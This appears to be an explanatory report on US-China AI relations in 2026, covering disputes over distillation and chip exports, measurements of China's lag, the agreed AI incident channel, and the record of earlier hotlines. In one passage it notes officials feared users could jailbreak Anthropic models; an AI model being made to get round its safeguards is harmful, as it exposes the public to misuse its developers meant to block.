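# The United States and China on AI: red lines, crisis hotlines, escalation doctrine and the incentive to strike first

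## What does it mean for the United States and China to have no trust over AI?

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI systems, and each government worries about what the other will do with them. By December 2026 they had reached two understandings. In September they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, meaning cases in which an AI system's failure, unexpected behaviour, theft or misuse causes serious harm or alarm. In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries' leaders had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions. Neither government has published working rules for the channel or an agreed definition of an incident, and the November understanding rests on spoken remarks.

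Both promises contrast with a year of open quarrelling. When Xi Jinping hosted Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, Chinese officials announced that the two sides would cooperate more on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips, and China's Ministry of Commerce had threatened to retaliate.

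### A phrase from computer security

When people say two states have "zero trust", they mean that neither side accepts the other's claims further than someone can check them. The phrase comes from computer security. Older office networks put a firewall at the edge and trusted whatever was already inside, so an intruder with one stolen password could move from machine to machine. Around 2010 John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, popularised a different design called zero trust, in which being inside the network doesn't give a user access to anything. Each request, such as one from a laptop in the accounts department for a payroll file, goes to a checkpoint that examines who is asking, from what device, and whether that person has a reason to use the file, and refuses the request if the check fails.

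This works because the owner of the network controls the checkpoint and loses only some convenience by refusing access. Governments mostly have neither advantage. An American official cannot walk into a laboratory in Hangzhou to see what a new model can do, and a Chinese general cannot inspect an American targeting system to learn whether a person really approves each strike. Neither government can avoid being affected by the other's AI. A government that cannot check its rival's AI tends to assume the worst and prepare for it. The rival cannot check the purpose of those preparations, so it tends to do the same.

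Verification, or checking independently that the other side is keeping an agreement, was difficult with nuclear weapons and is harder with AI. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and from the late 1980s American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites. But a trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes, and a rule that a human must approve an attack may depend on a software setting.

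AI also makes intentions harder to read. In *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao argues that a malfunctioning system may look like a coordinated attack from outside, and that these systems act so fast that officials have little time to tell the two apart. Xiao gives no example of this happening, so the argument is a forecast. The lack of trust would matter most in such a case, because an official who called the other capital to explain that an outage was an accident would be making the same claim an attacker would make.

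"Zero trust" is an exaggeration if taken literally, since the two presidents met three times in 2026 and a trade truce has held since 2025. The phrase describes the two countries' dealings over AI better than their relationship as a whole, because few claims about AI can be checked.

### Terms for a crisis

A red line is an act that a state says it will not tolerate, or that two states agree not to commit. It is meant to let a rival know where to stop before a crisis begins, and it becomes less effective if crossing it has no consequences. In 2012 President Barack Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. When Syrian forces used them the next year, he accepted a disarmament deal instead of launching air strikes.

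A crisis channel, or hotline, is a standing link that lets governments reach each other quickly in an emergency. After something has gone wrong, one side can use it to get an explanation before acting on a guess. Washington and Moscow opened a teleprinter hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether by intent, accident or misreading. An escalation doctrine is a military's settled ideas about which acts raise a conflict to a new level and how to limit that rise. NATO's doctrine of "flexible response", adopted in 1967, was to meet a Soviet attack at roughly the same level and hold nuclear weapons back as a deliberate later step. Doctrine matters in a crisis because commanders on both sides use it to judge what an act means. For example, one country might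 disable the other's largest AI data centre with a cyberattack that kills nobody. If the attacker's military treats this as espionage and the victim's treats it as an armed attack, the attacker may believe it has shown restraint while the victim prepares to strike back.

Governments also have gentler tools. A confidence-building measure is a modest step that makes a rival's actions easier to interpret, such as the 1988 agreement between Washington and Moscow to notify each other of ballistic missile launches. Track II dialogue means unofficial talks between experts from two countries, often with their governments' knowledge.

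A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes the other side is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, though historians dispute whether Egypt was about to attack. A state attacks preventively when it expects to be weaker, or to face a stronger rival, later on, as when Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. A convincing hotline call may calm a government that fears an attack tonight, but it does much less for one that fears the balance of power in two years, because even a true assurance about tonight doesn't address that fear.

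AI adds to the second fear. Some researchers and officials expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most mental work, followed by superintelligence, which would far exceed humans. A government that thought its rival was close to either might decide that waiting was riskier than acting.

### The quarrels of 2026

The longest-running dispute of the year is over copying AI models through distillation, in which developers put questions to a powerful "teacher" model and train a smaller "student" model on the answers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors of distilling American frontier models, the most capable general models, through proxy accounts that hid who was asking. On 8 September the National Security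 Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies also judged that the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop quotes them as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' strategy.

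A day later, China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless, said developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones, and said it would retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Beijing had already accused US AI firms in July of training their models on Chinese examples, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

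The most useful evidence comes from Reuters reporters, who reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They found plenty of distillation, much of it done openly. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. It also cannot reproduce everything the original model can do. The reporters found that Chinese officials encourage distillation in manufacturing but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

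Both sides therefore accept many of the facts. They dispute where ordinary use ends and theft begins, and Chinese developers have asked their regulator for guidance on that boundary. When US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no specific commitments.

On 12 June, between the April and September accusations, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national, from allied and rival countries alike, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. In its *Statement on the US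 government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which turned up minor software flaws that other public models could also find. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first restored access for more than 100 American companies and agencies, then relaxed the controls on 30 June. The order is weak evidence of hostility to China in particular, but it gives any foreign government reason to think that Washington will treat access to a model as an export it can stop within hours, on grounds it does not publish.

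Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China, resigned as chief executive on 12 November. Nvidia designs most of the world's leading AI chips. Press reports had described a relationship between him and Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US scrutiny over suspected chip smuggling. Some US intelligence suggested that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her, but nobody has proved this. On the day of the resignation, the US Attorney General said that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* reported that officials disagreed about the strength of the evidence and that Beijing denied the claim. Trump played the matter down in Shenzhen.

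Four days after the resignation, the Commerce Department issued its new chip rule. Lawyers had long expected the rule, so the affair may have hastened it but can hardly have been its only cause. Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have responded by renting chips in places such as Malaysia and using them over the internet. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

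The rule aims at the renting. As The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese-owned company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of computing power. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design that rates roughly 15,800 units apiece. The rule can also reach chips already in place if their use changes. Separately, it requires licences for certain advanced computing items bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and their owners, and must treat missing information as a warning sign to resolve before they ship. This comes close to zero trust in the original sense, with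 refusal as the default, and it is possible because here Washington does control the checkpoint. (The chips appear in the rule as "Super Intelligence" semiconductors. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for all AI and has nothing to do with whether a system exceeds human ability.)

China's commerce ministry responded on 17 November that the rule broke understandings between the two leaders and that China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Despite the summit's warmth, three US departments and agencies warned American firms on 30 November of growing risks in China, and the ministry accused the three of "malicious smearing", according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

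### How far China trails

All of these disputes involve how far China is behind the United States in AI. A count from early December 2026 puts China about three months behind, while a US government test in April put one leading Chinese model about eight months behind. The December count comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which takes the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and finds when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December the leading Chinese open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by 3 December the best public model scored 368.

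A month earlier, the same method gave a lag of 64 days. The lag has grown only because 29 days passed without a stronger Chinese open model, and it will keep growing by a day each day until one arrives. A politician could use accurate figures to show that China was falling behind or catching up, depending on the date chosen.

Other measurements of the gap differ because they test different things. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put it at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, but it used its own set of benchmarks and the model is now old. The disagreement was sharpest over Kimi K3 in July. K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for text on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, according to Axios' *China's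 open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). That same month, the British and American governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest leading models on hacking tasks. The hacking result probably matters more to a military planner.

None of these figures includes the models that companies keep private, which leave the most room for suspicion. One unannounced system could close a three-month gap, and neither government can see the other side's unannounced systems. There is also disagreement about why the gap has narrowed. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several, including better engineering, algorithms and data. Enforcement against distillation would widen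 the gap again if the American view is right, but if the Chinese view is right, it would achieve less and look to Beijing like an excuse to hold China down.

A larger measured lead over China might not calm Washington either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they lead China. Qian, a research scholar at the think tank GovAI, asked people in Washington with similar views how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian thinks their fear comes from other things, such as China's electricity supply, engineers and data, most of which matter little at the frontier while China is short of advanced chips. Without an agreed size, the lead can always seem too small, and each new measure to widen it gives Beijing more reason to distrust American aims. In September, the spokesperson for China's commerce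 ministry said the United States was seeking a monopoly over computing power.

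## How did the two governments come to agree on an AI warning channel?

The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents in the same month that China's commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly over computing power. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had discussed the idea nearly three years earlier, in November 2023 at Woodside, California, in the first high-level American and Chinese talks on the dangers of AI. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times report, Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI, and they authorised talks for the following year. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that he thought their conviction was sincere but that they felt much less urgency than the Americans.

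### Geneva and the lost year

On 14 May 2024, about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). Both delegations said they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war set off by a computer, but their public summaries differed. Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that the US National Security Council called the talks "candid and constructive" and said its envoys had raised the misuse of AI by China and others. Beijing said its representatives had rebuked Washington over "restrictions and pressure".

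The American side was blunter in private. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the large US delegation arrived with high hopes and quickly lost them. They said the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and steered the conversation towards export controls. Sullivan thinks this happened because Chinese leaders see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. He also thinks they did not expect AGI soon, so losing control of it sounded abstract to them.

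Ryan Hass, a former US official who helped run an earlier state visit by Xi, puts more of the blame on preparation. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he called the 2024 talks "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations for the agenda and the outcome.

If Hass is right, diplomats could fix the problem by agreeing on an agenda beforehand, but if Sullivan is right, a better agenda would help only if it required no concessions from China, which is roughly what the Americans offered in 2026. The named critics of Geneva are all American, though, and an official in Beijing might say that the Chinese delegation raised the AI problem it cared about most, losing access to chips. Chinese academics have been kinder to the meeting. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls it a pivotal step that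 formally established a dialogue between the governments.

That dialogue never had a second round. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Sullivan says he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the talks. He says the new administration was far more relaxed about AI and not very interested. According to the Fudan account, the planned second round never reached the agenda in 2025.

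Unofficial contact continued through a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University had been running for seven years by July 2026. R. David Edelman, an MIT researcher who takes part, said on a podcast that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not trust. He thinks it is useful to governments because they can adopt an idea that comes out of it or deny any connection with it.

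### Alarm over Mythos

Official interest in a channel returned in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic unveiled a model called Mythos. People in industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into the systems of banks, hospitals and government agencies. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Treasury Secretary Bessent had met the heads of the largest American banks about their vulnerabilities and was shaken by the meeting. He advised colleagues that the government should review future models before release. After Silicon Valley protested, the White House assured companies that any review would be voluntary.

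This partly explains why the Treasury, which has no obvious role in AI safety or military crises, came to lead American AI diplomacy with China. A second reason is that the White House had lost its main AI official. According to the Fudan account, David Sacks finished his term in March, and the two countries' trade teams were already discussing AI before the leaders met.

Chinese engineers were also alarmed. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and went to Geneva, said Mythos had impressed many of them "to the point of despair". They could not inspect it. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access, according to a New York Times report that Semafor cites.

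Many Americans opposed talks. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and expected a channel to lead to theft of intellectual property. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said in May that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they believed the winner of the AI race would take everything.

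Others worried less about holding talks than about getting a bad deal. The Los Angeles Times report describes a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by pleading that it is behind. Its example is China's entry into the World Trade Organization, on terms that Washington later thought had disadvantaged American companies. Remler urged the administration to keep its expectations "clear-eyed" and tied to American interests. People in the industry were advising the administration to seek narrow deals on single risks. A warning channel fits that advice well because it doesn't limit what either country can build.

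Some of the groundwork came from outside government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes how a delegation from the American think tank visited Shanghai and Beijing in late April and concluded that there was a basis for structured talks. By 10 May a senior administration official was telling reporters that the White House wanted a channel on AI like those it already had with China in other fields, though how formal it would be was "yet to be determined".

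### What Beijing settled in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days after he left, China's Foreign Ministry said the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Trump said they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Neither side published an agenda.

Bessent gave the most detail, in a television interview during the visit. He said the two countries would set up a protocol of good practice to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. As the Fudan account notes, this shifted the subject from what the two states might do to each other to a threat they share. The shift made agreement easier but left out the case in which one government suspects the other. Bessent added that the United States was able to have the conversation because it was ahead.

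Chips also came up in May, though the American accounts conflict. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said export controls were not a major topic. Trump first said the issue had not come up, then said it had. During the visit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the newest. US rules required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which Washington regarded as a safeguard, but the Fudan account says this raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. Nvidia had delivered none of the chips when the Fudan account appeared on 25 May.

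### Five days in September

The United States proposed the channel to China on Sunday 20 September, when Bessent and Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent suggested each government notify the other of AI incidents grave enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a line of communication, not a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen.

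Beijing did not respond publicly to the proposal at first. Li said the talks had been "not bad". The official readout, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentioned AI but not the proposal.

On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their "first dialogue on AI" under their existing trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Calling it the first leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva. Unlike those talks, the new dialogue has a regular forum and two senior sponsors. But it depends on the trade relationship, and most of its participants negotiate tariffs and investment.

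The politics of the previous weeks had not favoured anything more ambitious than a warning channel. Several heads of American AI companies had called for stricter regulation after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in public protest at the race towards superintelligence. Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and state-backed media dismissed them as fearmongering meant to help the United States. At the September summit, Trump told reporters that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. The channel did not require either government to slow down, which is probably why it survived when each suspected that a pause was a trick by the other.

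Xi's state visit to Washington ended on Friday 25 September. The White House published its account of the results late that night in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council, its cabinet, issued its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both.

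| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on their "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

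The two versions match closely and commit the governments to little. Each government agreed to at least one more conversation and to creating a channel at some unspecified time. Neither promised to report incidents, answer messages or hold off on any action while waiting for a reply. The American version uses the word "established" for the dialogue, but like the Chinese version, it describes only an agreement to set up the channel.

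The two governments' accounts, both published within a day of the summit, differ most visibly in what they call the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the State Council's English text kept "AI". The scope should be the same, since the Trump administration uses its term for all AI.

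CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) concluded that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts it consulted valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from growing. The governments also promised to speed up separate, much older work on crisis communications between their militaries.

Beijing has been cautious in describing the deal. At a Foreign Ministry briefing on 28 September, a foreign reporter asked whether China was changing its position. The reporter suggested that China had long argued for broad international rules on ethics and human control, while the mechanism resembled the American approach, which focuses narrowly on safety and warnings between particular parties. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should remain the main forum, and that China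 was also willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue. So China did not present the channel as a step towards joint American and Chinese leadership on AI, and may not want it to become one.

### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on 10 November, to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". This purpose was broader than the one he gave in May, which was to keep models from criminals, and it more directly addresses the danger of one government misreading the other.

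The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to use the coming meeting in Shenzhen to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgement in command. Neither topic had appeared in the September passages on AI. He also repeated that the two sides had agreed to create a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

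According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent said in the same speech that the number of meetings between Trump and Xi was historic and that the two presidents' relationship now defines the one between their countries. This may be accurate, and it helps explain how a proposal became an agreement in five days. But relying on that relationship is a weakness in an emergency arrangement, which should work even when the presidents are on bad terms or out of office. The Geneva dialogue lapsed within months of a change of president.

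VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), drawing on Reuters and its sources, reported that the emergency channel was still not operational in mid-November and that most communication ran directly between senior officials. The article is mainly about a separate initiative, a declaration by the United States and nine partners, among them Japan and Britain, to protect their AI supply chains, including against theft and smuggling of the technology. The State Department announced the signing on 15 November. Asked about it the next day, Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

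Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new rule on rented chips. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and for AI always to remain under human control. Bessent described a more specific understanding about human involvement in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. The meeting is evidence that the contacts can survive a quarrel, but weaker evidence of whether they could survive an incident in which one side blamed the other.

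### Unfinished business in December

The two governments' September texts had promised another exchange in or by November. On 24 November, a caption in the Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date, and that their teams were settling the agenda and participants in meetings and online. It named He Lifeng and Bessent as the leaders of the September round.

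Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the exchange took place, who attended or what it decided. They may have held it quietly or let the date slip. They may also have counted the conversations in Shenzhen, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue, as the exchange. By contrast, other parts of the September package have been easy to follow. Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reported that the farm trade group under the new Board of Trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November and that China's commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day. AI talks are more sensitive than farm talks, so this contrast is only suggestive.

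Much of the channel itself is also unknown to the public:

- which events count as an incident, and what a government must tell the other about one;
- which offices would send and receive messages, since Bessent and He lead the talks but nobody has said that they or their staff would take an urgent call;
- how quickly the receiving side should reply;
- when the channel will open.

Berkowitz raised the first of these the morning after the summit, and more than two months later neither government had answered it in public. They may have settled some details privately, since states have reasons to keep the workings of an emergency line secret. The mid-November report that the mechanism was not operational is therefore better evidence of unfinished work than the lack of published documents.

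The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The two governments have published no AI agenda for it, and the talks may focus on trade instead. The trade truce was due to end on 10 November but now runs to 10 January 2027.

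China runs the AI dialogue through its trade consultations, so a collapse of the trade truce could close the forum where officials are supposed to finish designing the channel. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that Beijing has put off its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and other minerals used in chips and weapons only until 27 January. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs, with a 20 per cent rate for China.

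## Why have earlier US-China hotlines often gone unanswered?

Washington and Beijing already have emergency lines for their presidents, defence chiefs, space officials and cybercrime investigators, so the channel for AI incidents will be at least the fifth. For decades American officials have complained that their Chinese counterparts rarely answer in a crisis, and usually compare these lines with the Cold War line between Washington and Moscow, which both sides used.

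### The Washington–Moscow line

*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea of a Moscow-Washington hotline to 1958, when the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested a direct link. Negotiations stalled until after the Cuban missile crisis, during which the Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a telegraph company's messenger. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes the Soviet ambassador recalling that his staff "could only pray" the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way.

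The US-Soviet *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) made each government responsible for keeping its end of the line working and for delivering messages promptly to its leader. It set no deadline for a reply. Each side wrote in its own language, so each gave the other four sets of teleprinter equipment in its own alphabet.

The original proposal was for a telephone, but the two governments chose text because a leader speaking live might lose his temper, phrase something badly or be mistranslated. A written message also gave both sides time to think.

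The United States and the Soviet Union first used their hotline in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Soviet Premier Aleksei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days, none longer than 500 words. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, on 8 June, Johnson told Kosygin, who had not heard about it and passed the news to Egypt. Two days later Kosygin threatened action, "including military", if Israel did not stop fighting. They exchanged six messages in little more than three hours, Johnson made no counter-threat, and the fighting ended.

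Johnson thought the line had eased the crisis, but Simon and Simon only partly agree. Moscow had left it silent for more than three weeks while the crisis grew. Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet leaders wrote their first message before the war began, perhaps to gain time for the Arab armies. The line was also faster than the diplomats, and on 6 June the Soviet negotiator in New York was still waiting for new orders while the leaders exchanged messages. Simon and Simon conclude that a hotline can carry information well but is poorly suited to negotiation. Washington or Moscow used the line in 11 known episodes during the Cold War, including the 1973 Arab-Israeli war and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

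### What Washington and Beijing built

The American and Chinese arrangements came one at a time over 22 years.

| Year | Arrangement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Regular talks on safety at sea and in the air |
| 1998 | Presidential line | Direct contact between the two leaders |
| 2008 | Defense telephone link, with video from 2015 | Calls between defence ministers and senior officers |
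| 2014 | Two non-binding memoranda | Notice of major military activities, and rules for encounters at sea and in the air |
| 2015 | Space hotline | Problems in orbit |
| 2016 | Cyber hotline | Cybercrime and related issues |
| 2020 | Crisis Communications Working Group | Talks on preventing and managing crises |

Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, point out that Beijing tends to agree to hotlines and similar agreements after a quarrel. Talks on the presidential line followed the 1996 confrontation over Taiwan, and the 2014 memoranda followed the American indictment of Chinese military hackers. They think Beijing values the negotiations, as a way to repair relations, much more than the resulting phone lines.

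To use the defence link, one capital sends the other a request for a call, and the other side has 48 hours or more to respond, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), an Associated Press report. The ministers can talk at once if both want to, but either government can wait without breaking the agreement.

David Sedney, who negotiated the arrangement for the Pentagon, said that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked Americans for holiday greetings, but when the subject was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders and then did not call back. *A Military Hotline Would Mean Little*, a Hudson Institute commentary, had already argued in 2007 that a line could not overcome differences in how the two defence establishments respond to emergencies.

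### The record of calls

In 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington said the bombing was an accident. President Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days and suspended military contacts.

Two years later a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane, which landed on the Chinese island of Hainan with its crew. Accounts differ on how long China took to respond. Freeman and McFarland write that China's foreign ministry waited 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. Pacific Forum (2022) says that Chinese officials answered no calls for 24 hours, and quotes John Keefe, an American embassy official, who called it "the day of phone calls not returned". President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*.

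The defence link did not change much. When Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in March 2009, American calls went unanswered, and the two militaries did not talk until about a day later. In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. Its crew acknowledged American radio messages asking for the drone back, then ignored them, and neither side seems to have used the link.

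In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The following February, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Austin asked for a call within hours, but the Chinese defence minister declined, and his ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for one. American officials had thought the hotline existed for this sort of event.

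The best-known success came in autumn 2020, when the Pentagon learned, partly through Track II contacts, that Chinese commanders feared Donald Trump would order a surprise attack before the US election. Milley called his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, and reportedly told him, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." He called again after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and the two generals talked for more than an hour, according to *A Crisis in Communication* (Chen, 2023). Chen thinks Li took that call largely because Beijing was unsure where American politics was heading.

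In both successes, the Chinese side was afraid and wanted information that only the Americans had. In the failures, Beijing was angry about something the Americans had done, or the Americans wanted something from China. After an AI accident, Beijing might welcome a call explaining an American system's strange behavior as a malfunction but refuse one demanding to know what a Chinese system was doing.

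The record covers only about nine episodes, and most of what is known about them comes from American officials. Ruhl notes that most crisis communications are classified, and a call that settled something may never become public, while newspapers soon report a refusal. The refusals are real, but their share of all calls is unknown.

### Four explanations

Freeman and McFarland summarize Chinese leaders' view of American safety proposals as "seatbelts for speeders". A driver who feels protected may drive faster. Beijing suspects that hotlines and codes of conduct make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China, and so encourage them to do it more. On this view, the risk of an accident helps keep the Americans away, so Beijing has little reason to reduce it.

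This argument fits the incidents of 2001 and 2009, which began with American intelligence-gathering close to China. Beijing still objects to such operations. Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026) reports that after maritime safety talks in Hawaii in May 2026, a Chinese military statement praised communication but also condemned "close-in reconnaissance". The argument fits the balloon incident badly, because the intruder was Chinese. A looser version fits better. According to the Associated Press, Chinese leaders suspect that Americans use hotlines to avoid the consequences of a provocation, and Beijing saw shooting down the balloon as a provocation. The argument also doesn't explain why Beijing accepted rules for military encounters in 2014 and still reviews them with the Americans every year.

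Another explanation is that Chinese officials cannot speak until the top leadership has decided what to say, which may take days. Freeman and McFarland write that information in the Chinese system mostly flows downwards, and that a lower official who dealt directly with a foreign government could be accused of foreign influence. This accounts well for Sedney's experience and for the delays of 12 or 24 hours, but it cannot explain 1999, when the top leader himself refused the call.

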